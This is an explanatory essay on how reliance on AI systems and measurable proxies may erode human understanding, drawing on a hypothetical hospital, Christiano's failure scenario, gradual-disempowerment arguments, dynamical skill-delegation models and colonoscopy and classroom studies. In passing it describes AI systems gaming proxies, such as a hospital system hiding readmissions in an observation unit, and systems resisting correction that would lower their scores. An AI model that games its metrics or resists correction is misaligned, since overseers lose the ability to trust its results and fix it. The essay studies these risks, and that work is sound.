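# Reliance on Measurable Proxies and Declining Human Understanding: When the Process Stabilizes and When It Runs Away

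## How reliance on proxies and loss of understanding feed each other

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they find hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, governments use GDP for welfare, and universities use citations for good research. The philosopher Sven Neth gives these examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* and adds that each measure is related to what people value but doesn't capture all of it. People have long used proxies, and most are useful. AI systems change the situation because they are very good at raising whatever number people choose. As these systems take over more of the work, fewer people do enough of it themselves to notice when the number no longer tracks the goal.

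Greater reliance on AI systems and proxies may reduce people's understanding, and reduced understanding may in turn increase their reliance. Reliance here means the share of work or decisions that people hand to AI systems or settle by a proxy. Understanding means people's ability to explain a piece of work, check it and, if necessary, redo it without the AI system. The process might settle into a workable division of labor, or reliance might keep growing as understanding declines.

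### The loop in one hospital

Suppose managers run a hospital by a quality score that combines the share of patients who return within thirty days, the average length of stay and a patient survey. The hospital buys an AI system that proposes treatments and discharge dates, and the vendor tunes it to raise the score. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI system optimizes diagnoses for patient satisfaction. In the first year, physicians read every proposal, reject a fair number and can explain why. The score goes up, and much of the improvement is real.

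Managers then see more patients passing through without more complaints, so they give each physician more beds. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that organizations generally respond to smooth throughput by raising quotas, which leaves people less time to verify and wears down their ability to do so. For example, a physician with four minutes per patient can see that the summary reads well and that the ward's score is green, but she cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind a discharge date.

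People already take such shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which chatbot users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers treated an AI agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

So people who understand less rely more on what they can measure. That reliance further reduces their understanding, because they do less of the work and look at it less closely. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with a chat model, and knew a third only from its description. The researchers planted errors in all three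 methods and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in code they had written than in code they had generated, and worked 20% faster. These differences are modest, and the programs were very small. But comprehension dropped significantly among participants who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task, the group most relevant to this feedback loop. Participants also finished the programming itself significantly faster with the chat model, so relying on it was sensible at the time.

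At the hospital, the vendor retrains the system on the proposals that physicians accepted, which makes acceptance a second proxy. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a tired overseer approves quickly, and that if approvals count as success, training will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They call this a potential feedback loop and do not claim to have observed it.

In the last step, reliance on a proxy erodes the understanding people need to repair it. Suppose the system begins to place returning patients in an observation unit, where they do not count as readmitted. A physician who knows the ward would notice within weeks and ask for a better proxy, but one who knows the ward only through its dashboard would just see readmissions fall.

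The evidence for the whole cycle is weaker than the evidence for its parts. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of 299 students in science and engineering, proposes a "cognitive debt cycle" in which delegating to AI weakens the ability to work alone, which makes the AI more necessary. A survey cannot show that such a cycle keeps reinforcing itself, and the paper offers it only as a possibility. The survey also found that more senior students, and those with more AI experience, had not automatically become more careful users, which is discouraging for self-correction.

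### What pushes the other way

Failures are the most obvious check on this process because they can send people back to the work, but they can also make people rely more on the tool. When a patient whom the system sent home too early comes back in an ambulance, everyone goes back to reading the system's proposals for some weeks. Similarly, software practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describe hitting a tricky bug and only then having to build the mental model they skipped when they generated the code. But they also report that some systems are so fragile that each cleanup adds risk, and that a skill they could once practice with a text editor now requires a subscription.

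*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that reliance on a system can grow with every satisfactory use, while severe failures may be too rare to bring it back to the level the system warrants.

Scarcity can also slow the loss of understanding. If only a handful of physicians in a region can still run a ward unaided, hospitals should compete to hire them, and the higher salaries should attract students. But expectations about AI can prevent this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls the problem anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skill beforehand, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. A student choosing a specialty considers its prospects fifteen years ahead, so a shortage today may attract nobody if students expect AI to do the work by then.

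Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that it does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand. They propose a stricter rule for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, that work would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues found no published assurance regime for the most advanced AI that requires this.

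The prospect of an audit may help by itself. Oertel and colleagues recount experiments in which people who offloaded mental work did worse on a surprise memory test, while people who had to offload but knew the test was coming did almost no worse. A rule can also become another proxy. If the hospital requires three minutes per review, a hurried physician will just leave the window open for three minutes. Each of these safeguards also takes time or money, which rivals may choose not to spend.

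### Christiano's account and the vinegar diet

The question goes back to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Its first part distinguishes goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that require understanding. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep whatever works. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can measure the result soon enough. That takes someone who understands what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the existing advantage of goals that are easy to measure.

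Christiano expected institutions to harness this power through proxies, which would then stop serving their purposes. A police force that optimizes for few complaints and a high reported sense of security ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. For a while, people would notice such problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. As the system grew more complex, people would no longer be able to reason out these repairs and would have to find them by trial and error, again aiming at some measurable target. He doubted that there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. He was describing how failure would look if it came, and he wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

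An early objection was that people notice bad proxies and drop them. The standard illustration is George Dantzig, who invented a practical method for solving large optimization problems in the 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. He told the story in a 1990 essay, which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) discusses. The computer's first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. On this view, people always apply new methods too widely at first, then find the limits and stop, usually without much harm, just as decades of computing did not make anyone forget about love or justice. The objection was also partly empirical, since by 2019 machine learning was already in wide use and the predicted drift was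 hard to see.

Everything in Dantzig's case favored correction: he could read the whole answer, he knew what people could eat, he had not yet drunk any vinegar, and no competitor was gaining on him while he hesitated. The hospital has few of these advantages. Its system acts on patients as well as giving advice, the harm from a bad discharge policy may take years to appear in the records, and the people who could recognize that harm are losing practice.

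Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, listed reasons why people might see the problem and still not fix it. Competitors punish whoever stops first. Those who profit lobby against change. The measurable results look good, so people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the systems and closes the schools that taught the old skills. The systems may also resist correction, because it would lower their scores. Clarke also gave an example of people catching a gamed measure. American police departments using a statistics system called CompStat underreported crime to improve their figures, and this eventually came out. Clarke suspected that tampering by a machine learning system would be harder to expose, because such systems are opaque. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that they are easier to inspect than human beings,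 so replacing staff with them one by one need not make an institution more opaque.

Whether people correct a bad proxy depends on how soon the damage shows, how much effort or money a check takes, whether anyone can still do the check, and whether competitors leave them time for it, so the answer differs from case to case.

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues widened the question from single proxies to whole societies. They argued that economies and states serve people reasonably well in part because they cannot run without human labor and thought, and that AI removes this dependence. People would not necessarily notice the change and stop it, in their view, because companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the gains on shaping policy and opinion, so pressure from one area can overcome a safeguard in another. They left open whether there are tipping points and, if so, where.

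### Three outcomes that people confuse

The hospital might lose some skill before the loss levels off. Physicians forget dosing rules that the system handles well, but they keep examining patients and catch most serious errors. They check more after a bad month and a little less after a quiet year, so their understanding stays around the same level. This is a stable equilibrium, a state to which things return after a small disturbance. Roughly the same happened with calculators, which took over arithmetic, though people still had to know which calculation to do.

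Or the hospital might cross a tipping point, after which the loop carries it to a different stable state without any further push. Senior physicians retire, juniors have never managed a case alone, and soon almost nobody can judge one unaided. Because this state is also stable, the effect of a single refresher course fades and the ward slides back. The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar have modeled something like this for the knowledge that a society shares. As Kallel (2026) explains in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, individual effort to learn also adds to this shared knowledge in their model, and if people cut that effort sharply enough when AI answers their questions, the shared knowledge can settle at a low level. Kallel objects that the result depends on how sharply people do cut back, which nobody has measured.

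In a third hospital, the physicians know as much as they ever did, but the system makes a hundred times as many decisions. The gap between what AI systems do and what people understand can widen even when human understanding holds steady or improves. This gap can grow without limit, whereas understanding can only fall to zero.

AI laboratories may be the clearest current case. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. They argue that there will be too much output for people to oversee long before it becomes too difficult for experts. But the evidence on what staff understand is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity and on how often people intervene, but none on whether people could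 explain the work. AI can also help people understand systems too large for anyone to read, by summarizing them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) calls this a paradox of autonomy, because the same tools generate more software to understand and can distort the evidence they summarize.

Both the slide to the floor and the widening gap count as runaway, meaning change that feeds itself and continues until it reaches a limit, if there is one. They call for different remedies, because training physicians might prevent the slide but does little about a gap that grows because the system does more every month. A gap matters when somebody needs to check the system and no one can. It isn't harmful in itself, since most people understand almost nothing of the power grid.

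Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, doubted that the mild outcome is possible and called the intermediate scenarios unstable. He argued that if AI systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, people will use them to fix the remaining bad proxies, but that if people can no longer reverse what has happened, they will go on to lose nearly all control.

### What the formal models leave out

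Most mathematical work on the loop tracks skill and delegation rather than understanding and reliance on proxies. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates some fraction of tasks to an AI. Skill grows with practice and decays without it. If the fraction stays fixed, skill settles at a single level. If the learner delegates more whenever the AI performs better, the learner can end up with either high skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation.

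In that model, an outside evaluator grades every task against a fixed target, so learners who outperform the AI see this and delegate less. The hospital has only the score, which the system is raising, and a physician whose patients do better may still score worse. The hospital therefore lacks one of the model's checks on delegation. A variant of the model captures part of this problem by showing that more starting points lead to the low-skill end when learners overestimate the AI. A score that overstates the AI's performance by a constant amount should have much the same effect, but the variant does not cover a score that drifts further every year.

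Skill is also an imperfect stand-in for understanding. A physician who could no longer make a diagnosis alone might still be able to check one, and Huang and Vishnoi leave the separation of producing work from reviewing it to future research. Both of their quantities also range from zero to one, so no gap can grow without limit. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) comes closer to modeling unlimited growth, because its debt compounds as missing foundations make later learning and error detection harder. But its state variables are a person's cognitive capital and debt, and neither measures how far a proxy has moved from its purpose. Applying these models' results to understanding and proxies requires assuming that people who lose the ability to do a task also lose the ability to check it, and specifying the direction in which the proxy errs.

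## When a reinforcing loop settles and when it tips

Suppose a new bed quota leads the hospital's physicians to hand four more of every hundred decisions to the AI system. With less practice, they understand a little less, so they hand over another two. Their understanding then declines further, and they hand over one more, then half of one, and so on. The total approaches eight decisions per hundred, twice the original four. Engineers use the term loop gain, or g, for the fraction of a change that returns after one trip around the loop, which is 0.5 in this example. Whenever g is below 1, the total is the initial change divided by (1 − g).

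If g is 0.9, the rounds run 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and add up to 40 decisions, ten times the initial change. The process also takes much longer to settle. The first four rounds make up 94% of the total when g is 0.5 but only 34% when it is 0.9, so someone who watches the early rounds can badly underestimate the final total. Small errors in estimating g matter too, since the total would double to 80 if g were 0.95.

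At g = 1, every round adds another four decisions, and above 1 each round adds more than the last. The formula then stops working (for g = 1.1 it gives minus 40). But physicians can't hand over more than 100 of every 100 decisions, and their understanding can't fall below zero, so the growth has to stop. Where it stops depends on what mathematicians call nonlinear limits, meaning how the gain changes along the way.

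The gain is the amount of understanding physicians lose for each extra decision they hand over, multiplied by the number of further decisions they hand over for each unit of understanding lost. Both can vary. Physicians who still know the ward well may see no reason to defer to the system after losing a little practice, so the gain is low. It may rise above 1 once they begin to doubt their own judgment, and fall again when they have little understanding left to lose. In that case the ward has two stable equilibria, one with high understanding and one with low, and a tipping point between them. Each equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

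Two stable states also allow damage to outlast its cause, an effect called hysteresis. Suppose managers raise the quota from ten beds per physician to fourteen, and the ward tips. When they return the quota to ten, physicians who no longer trust their own judgment keep deferring to the system, and the ward recovers only if the quota drops to six.

### A learner who delegates whenever the AI does better

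The model by Huang and Vishnoi is a good place to see how two stable states arise. Let S be a learner's skill, D the share of tasks the learner delegates, and A the skill of the AI, all between 0 and 1. The two equations are:

dS/dt = S(1 − S) × [(1 − D)(1 − S) − cDS]

dD/dt = kD(1 − D) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

The first equation gives the rate at which skill changes. The term (1 − D)(1 − S) represents learning, which happens only on tasks people do themselves and is faster when they still make many errors. The term cDS represents forgetting, which has strength c and grows with the share of tasks delegated and the skill left to lose. The factor S(1 − S) slows all change when skill is near 0 or 1 and keeps skill within that range. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor for its mathematical properties and do not claim that human learning has exactly this form.

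The second equation describes how delegation changes depending on the learner's results and the AI's. The learner's average loss is (1 − S)², the squared distance from perfect performance, and the AI's is (1 − A)². Delegation rises when the learner's loss is larger and falls when the AI's is. The constant k sets how quickly the learner reacts, and D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

If a teacher fixes D, the share of tasks that learners delegate, only the first equation matters. As skill rises, learning slows and forgetting speeds up, so skill settles at one level, (1 − D)/(1 − D + cD), wherever it started. With c = 2, learners who must delegate a tenth of their tasks end up at a skill of 0.82, those who must delegate half at 0.33, and those who must delegate nine tenths at 0.05. A loop can therefore settle at a point where people have almost no skill.

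If learners choose D by comparing results, the system has two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. Learning and forgetting can also balance at one point in between, where the learner is as good as the AI and has no reason to change D. For an AI skill of 0.5 and c = 2, this point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third, where learning (⅔ × 0.5) and forgetting (2 × ⅓ × 0.5) both equal one third.

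That balance is fragile. A learner who delegates 40% of tasks has learning of 0.3 and forgetting of 0.4, so skill drops below the AI's, the AI gets better results, and the learner delegates more. At 25%, learning is 0.375 and forgetting is 0.25, so skill climbs above the AI's and the learner gradually stops using it. Mathematicians call this balance point a saddle because nearby paths lead toward it from some directions and away from it in others, like the slopes at a mountain pass. The few paths that lead exactly to the saddle form the boundary curve between the two basins.

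The boundary rises with skill. A beginner may cross it by delegating only a modest amount. An expert can delegate much more, but one who delegates nearly everything will also lose the skill. Reacting quickly to results hurts learners who start below the AI's level, because they switch to using the AI sooner, but it helps those who start above that level.

### Why better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely

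A learner with a skill of 0.7 who delegates a fifth of her work outperforms an AI with a skill of 0.5, so she delegates less over time and ends up with full skill. If a new version raises the AI's skill to 0.8, she ends up with no skill from the same starting point. The saddle has moved to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of one ninth, which puts her in the other basin. Better AI raises the level she has to reach before working alone looks worthwhile, and meanwhile she practices less. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for any learner who delegates at all and isn't yet perfect, some level of AI skill below 1 is high enough to put that learner in the low-skill basin.

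The decline is hard to notice because AI does help at first. Huang and Vishnoi compare the same learner with and without AI, starting below the AI's skill level. The assisted learner may do better for a while, but the unassisted one keeps improving. The advantage of assistance disappears for good no later than when the unassisted learner catches up with the AI. That can take a long time. In their model, a learner who starts at a skill of 0.4 needs about fifteen times as long to catch up with an AI at 0.9 as with one at 0.5. An experiment that ends before the unassisted learner catches up may find only gains.

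However, better AI reduces the loss from the low-skill outcome. Someone who delegates everything performs exactly as well as the AI, so their permanent loss is (1 − A)², where A is the AI's skill. This is 0.25 when A is 0.5 but only 0.01 when A is 0.9. Losing the skill hardly affects results if the AI is excellent, always available and correctly graded. The loss matters when the AI fails, or when the grade is a proxy that has drifted from what it was meant to measure and nobody can tell anymore.

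The model probably overstates how much people would delegate. If the AI is even slightly better on average, the learner keeps delegating more until the AI does everything. Huang and Vishnoi do consider an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others, but their learner responds only to its average performance. A learner who could tell the two kinds of task apart would keep doing the ones the AI is bad at, and so would keep practicing. People may also learn by studying what the AI produced. A variant of the model that allows this still has two stable states, but skill in the lower one is above zero. For example, if learning from the AI is half as strong as forgetting, the learner in that state ends up with a third of the AI's skill.

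### Losing a skill and getting it back

The AI's quality doesn't appear at all in the model by Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*. What varies is how available a tool is, from never (V = 0) to always (V = 1), and how much of its workings a user can reconstruct, which Krakauer calls its transparency, T. With S and D again standing for skill and reliance, the equations are:

dS/dt = r(1 − D)(T − S) − mDS

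dD/dt = bV f(S)(1 − D) − [u(1 − V) + e]D

People learn from the steps they carry out themselves, up to a ceiling of T, and forget in proportion to what they hand over to the tool. Reliance grows when the tool is available and the temptation to use it, f(S), is strong. It declines when the tool is unavailable, and also at a small constant rate e. The letters r, m, b and u are fixed rates. Temptation drops steeply around a skill of 0.5, from 92% of its maximum at a skill of 0.3 to 8% at a skill of 0.7.

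At an availability of 0.6, this gives two stable levels of skill, 0.99 and 0.19, and an unstable one at 0.67. The parameters imply a loop gain of about 0.14 at the upper stable level, 0.04 at the lower and 2.3 at the unstable level, so small disturbances die out near either stable level and grow near the unstable one.

When availability rises past about 0.87, the upper stable state disappears, and the skill of even a well-trained user collapses to around 0.07. There is little warning, since a user right at the threshold still has a skill of about 0.91. Reducing availability to 0.8 or 0.5 afterward doesn't restore the skill, because the lower state stays stable until availability falls to about 0.38. Someone who never learned the skill won't acquire it while availability is above that lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether the user had already learned the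 skill. Krakauer gives the example of two people with equal access to the same calculator. The one who learned arithmetic first can still do it by hand decades later, and the other never learns.

The thresholds are values on an abstract scale, and nobody has worked out what 0.87 would mean in hours of use per day. They also apply only to fully transparent tools, such as a map or an abacus, whose workings people can learn to reproduce in their heads. Satellite navigation hides its calculations, and Krakauer estimates its transparency at 0.25 without measuring it. If a tool's transparency is below the skill level at which temptation sets in, practice can't raise anyone's skill enough to escape the temptation, and every user ends up dependent, however skilled they were at first. People can learn from a language model if they reconstruct and verify its output, but not if they simply accept its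 answers, so it can fall on either side of that level.

The result for opaque tools depends on a strong assumption. Krakauer describes people who always learn through the tool, so a navigator who switches the device off and finds her own way still can't exceed its ceiling of 0.25. In reality, she could learn from the streets, so an opaque tool would be dangerous only to the extent that people stop practicing without it.

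Skill can also decline without a tipping point. When Krakauer adds a penalty for acquiring and maintaining skill, the two thresholds move toward each other and merge once the penalty is high enough. Beyond that point, skill declines steadily as availability rises, without sudden collapse or hysteresis, and is lower at every level of availability than in the competent state. If a person's work consists of a limited number of steps, a run of bad luck can also push them out of the competent state, which therefore lasts a long time but not forever.

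In a population version, each person either learns the skill, which takes a known amount of effort, or leaves the task to the tool and risks its failure. Krakauer assumes that the tool fails more often when fewer people use it, with a failure rate of zero when everyone depends on it and 60% when nobody does. If everyone else depends on the tool, learning the skill is a waste of effort, and if everyone else has learned it, the tool is too unreliable to depend on. So nearly everyone ends up making the same choice, and a society can get stuck in dependence even if most people would prefer to be competent. But failures could plausibly become more frequent as dependence spreads, because fewer people would understand the task well enough to catch the tool's errors. Learning would then be most worthwhile when few people do it, and the population would settle at a stable mix of people who learn the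 skill and people who depend on the tool.

### A threshold that AI passed in 2023

The most specific claim about a tipping point comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They conclude that human skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert human ability. Their name for this comes from ecology, where adding food for a prey species can destabilize the balance between predators and prey. In the same letters as before, with A for the AI's capability, their equations are:

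dS/dt = α(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − D) − βSD

dD/dt = γ(A − S)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

People learn at rate α from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already know something. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them start learning again from almost nothing. They forget at rate β in proportion to what they delegate. Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the strength of social pressure.

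Without random variation, full skill with no delegation is stable until AI capability, A, reaches the threshold of 1. But in Park and colleagues' simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, average final skill was above 0.8 when A was below 0.8, but only 0.59 at A = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.95. They attribute the lower threshold to noise, which pushes some people across the basin boundary while the full-skill state is still stable.

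The starting point is a more likely explanation. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. With the paper's standard rates and an AI capability of 0.85, the saddle lies at a skill of about 0.94 and a delegation of about 0.09. The simulated people are less skilled than that and delegate slightly more, so they begin in the low-skill basin and would decline even without noise. (The match isn't exact, because the simulations also limit the range of tasks AI can do and the printed equations don't.) The supplementary material supports this reading. It reports a threshold near 0.85 for the noise-free equations too, and it shows that people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate only 2% stay near full skill until the AI's capability reaches 1. The 0.85 threshold is therefore specific to a population with this starting skill and these delegation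 habits, and a better trained population would have a higher one.

To apply the threshold to real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores by expert human scores on four tests: general knowledge, short programming tasks, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a lower estimate of its bar exam result, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. By their table, AI passed the threshold in 2023, or 2024 at the latest.

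A general collapse of skill did not follow right away. This doesn't refute the model, because a time step has no fixed length. The forgetting rates that Park and colleagues fitted to existing studies range from about 5% per study session to 0.2% per month, so a collapse could take weeks or decades. But without a fixed time step, the claim is hard to test. The medical exam also suggests that test scores are a poor measure of A. GPT-4 already matched experts on it in 2023, and at A = 1 full dependence is the model's only stable outcome, whatever people's initial skill. Physicians did not then hand over patient care, because an exam covers only part of their work and because law and liability limit what they can delegate. Park and colleagues call the benchmark figures upper bounds and the threshold a hypothesis.

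Their best evidence is a close fit to mathematics scores from the international PISA school tests, with 102 data points from 15 countries and only three parameters. However, they used each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation and entered it into the first equation as an external input. The fit left out the second equation, in which people delegate more as they fall behind the AI. Since that response creates the tipping point, the school data can support the learning and forgetting terms but not the existence of a threshold.

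Park and colleagues also overstate how permanent the loss would be. They write that people with no skill left would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half of full skill after giving up AI entirely, and that a society might need centuries. That estimate assumes learning stays at its slow initial pace. In their equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, and with their rates the recovery takes about 92 steps. Skill takes about as long to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under full delegation. A sensitivity analysis elsewhere in the paper gives a recovery time of 78 steps. In this model, people stay dependent mostly because they keep delegating while the AI is available.

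### Where the second stable state comes from

In all three models, the second stable state disappears if delegation stays fixed. The tipping point appears only if people who lose skill respond by practicing even less, and only if that response is strong enough. Krakauer sets the steepness of the temptation curve at 12. At 6, with everything else unchanged, the loop gain stays below 1 at every equilibrium, and only one stable state remains at any level of availability. The experiments he cites show that people delegate more when they are less competent, but not that delegation rises as sharply as a tipping point requires.

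Difficulty in relearning can also create a tipping point. In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which people maintain through exploration (diagnosing, experimenting and revising). AI that supplies the answer first cuts exploration short. The amount of AI use in the model doesn't depend on how capable people are, but capacity becomes harder to rebuild as it shrinks, because the mentors, routines and prior knowledge that make practice productive disappear along with it. Battu calls this increasing returns. Without it, the model would have one stable level of capacity and a smooth recovery.

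With increasing returns, capacity can stay low even after AI use returns to zero. In Battu's main numerical example, the high-capacity state disappears when AI use exceeds 58% of its maximum. If people stop using AI before their capacity falls below about 5%, they recover on their own. Below that threshold, they need retraining or other direct help to get back above it. The numbers are illustrative, but there can be a long period during which withdrawing AI still works. If AI instead adds to exploration, for instance by proposing rival hypotheses that the user has to evaluate, more AI use raises capacity and makes a collapse less likely.

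The model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) has no tipping point because its workers respond to lost skill in the opposite way. Each worker aims for the level of output at which more effort is no longer worthwhile, and works hard enough to make up for whatever skill and AI don't provide. Workers who lose skill therefore work harder and tend to regain it. The loop corrects itself, and over time the distribution of skill becomes the same regardless of the skill workers started with.

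More AI can still lower average productivity in this model. It raises output at every skill level, but it also reduces effort, so more workers end up at the lower levels. Aouad and colleagues show that the second effect can outweigh the first if skills decay quickly and depend heavily on effort.

Their result changes when the ability to check AI output depends on skill. Suppose the AI fails a fifth of the time, and effort is worthwhile only if it has more than a 30% chance of being useful. Unskilled workers can't tell good output from bad, so their effort has only a 20% chance of being useful and they make none. Skilled workers recognize the failures and work on exactly those cases, which keeps them skilled. Under these conditions the reinforcing loop returns, and the population can split into a low-skill and a high-skill group with few people in between. Individuals still occasionally move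 between the groups, so nobody is permanently stuck in either.

| Model | How lost skill leads to further loss | If people stop using AI entirely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and Vishnoi | The AI does better by comparison, so people delegate more | Skill returns from any level above zero |
| Krakauer | The temptation to use the tool rises sharply | Skill returns, up to the tool's transparency |
| Park and colleagues | The AI does better by comparison, and others delegate too | Skill returns, slowly at first |
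| Battu | What remains is harder to build on | Capacity stays low if it has fallen too far |
| Aouad and colleagues | It doesn't, unless unskilled people are also worse at checking | The distribution of skill shifts back up |

How these results apply to understanding and proxies depends on how an institution responds when its people understand less. A hospital that notices the loss and schedules more independent case reviews behaves like the workers in the basic model of Aouad and colleagues. A hospital that sees its quality score rising and cuts reviews behaves like the learner of Huang and Vishnoi, except that better work by its physicians may never show up in the score.

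Experiments could distinguish these cases. Battu proposes bringing groups to the same final level of AI use by different routes and then giving them unfamiliar problems to solve without help. Krakauer suggests raising a tool's availability until people lose the skill, then lowering it to see when the skill returns. Huang and Vishnoi say it would count against their model if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled. If only current access to AI mattered, there would be no need to assume a tipping point. The evidence for two stable states is so far indirect. Krakauer's main example is airline pilots who rarely fly by hand, lose confidence and therefore prefer the autopilot. He knows of no study that has measured all the parts of the loop together.

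## How fast human skill fades and what preserves it

Suppose three physicians at the hospital miss the same tumor on a day when the AI system is down. The first used to catch such tumors but has lost the ability. The second trained with the system running and never learned to catch them. The third is only out of practice and would return to her old standard after two weeks of unaided work. A test that day would give all three the same score, but the hospital could recover quickly only if most of its staff were like the third physician.

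Most research on AI and skill relies on tests of how well people perform without AI after working with it. The scores alone don't show whether people lost a skill, never acquired it, or could quickly get it back.

### Experienced doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that AI makes clinicians worse. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined records from four Polish centers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off depending on the date, so doctors kept doing some procedures without it.

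In the three months before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

Something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors were busier, and their patients may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. Detection fell most at the centers that started with the highest rates, which could be regression to the mean. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only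 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already lost skill, but a change in patients or workload would also explain these figures.

If AI did cause the drop, it probably wasn't because the doctors forgot their skills, since they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. A lapse of attention could appear within weeks and might disappear just as fast.

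Two other studies found no such loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a single center for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. In 4,712 matched procedures, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. This study was not randomized either, and three years of added experience could have hidden a small loss of skill.

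In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 procedures. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterward. The odds of finding one after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with a modest loss, but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI and showed no significant change from their starting level after losing it. However, three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

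Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may last only while doctors still use AI for some of their work, which would mean their skill is dormant. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, and their skill would then have had little reason to fade. Nobody has yet measured the same doctors' unaided work before, during and after a period in which they clearly depended on AI.

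### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced it, then took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some could also chat with GPT-4, and some had a tutor version of GPT-4 that gave hints and withheld the answer.

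The plain chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users scored about the same on the exam as students without AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, students without AI averaged 0.32 on the exam, so the 17% drop was 0.054 points.

Students often asked for the answer, and GPT-4 got it right only about half the time. But its error rate on a practice problem had little effect on how students did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues therefore think students were harmed mainly by skipping the work and less by learning wrong methods. Students who had used the plain chat did not believe they had learned less.

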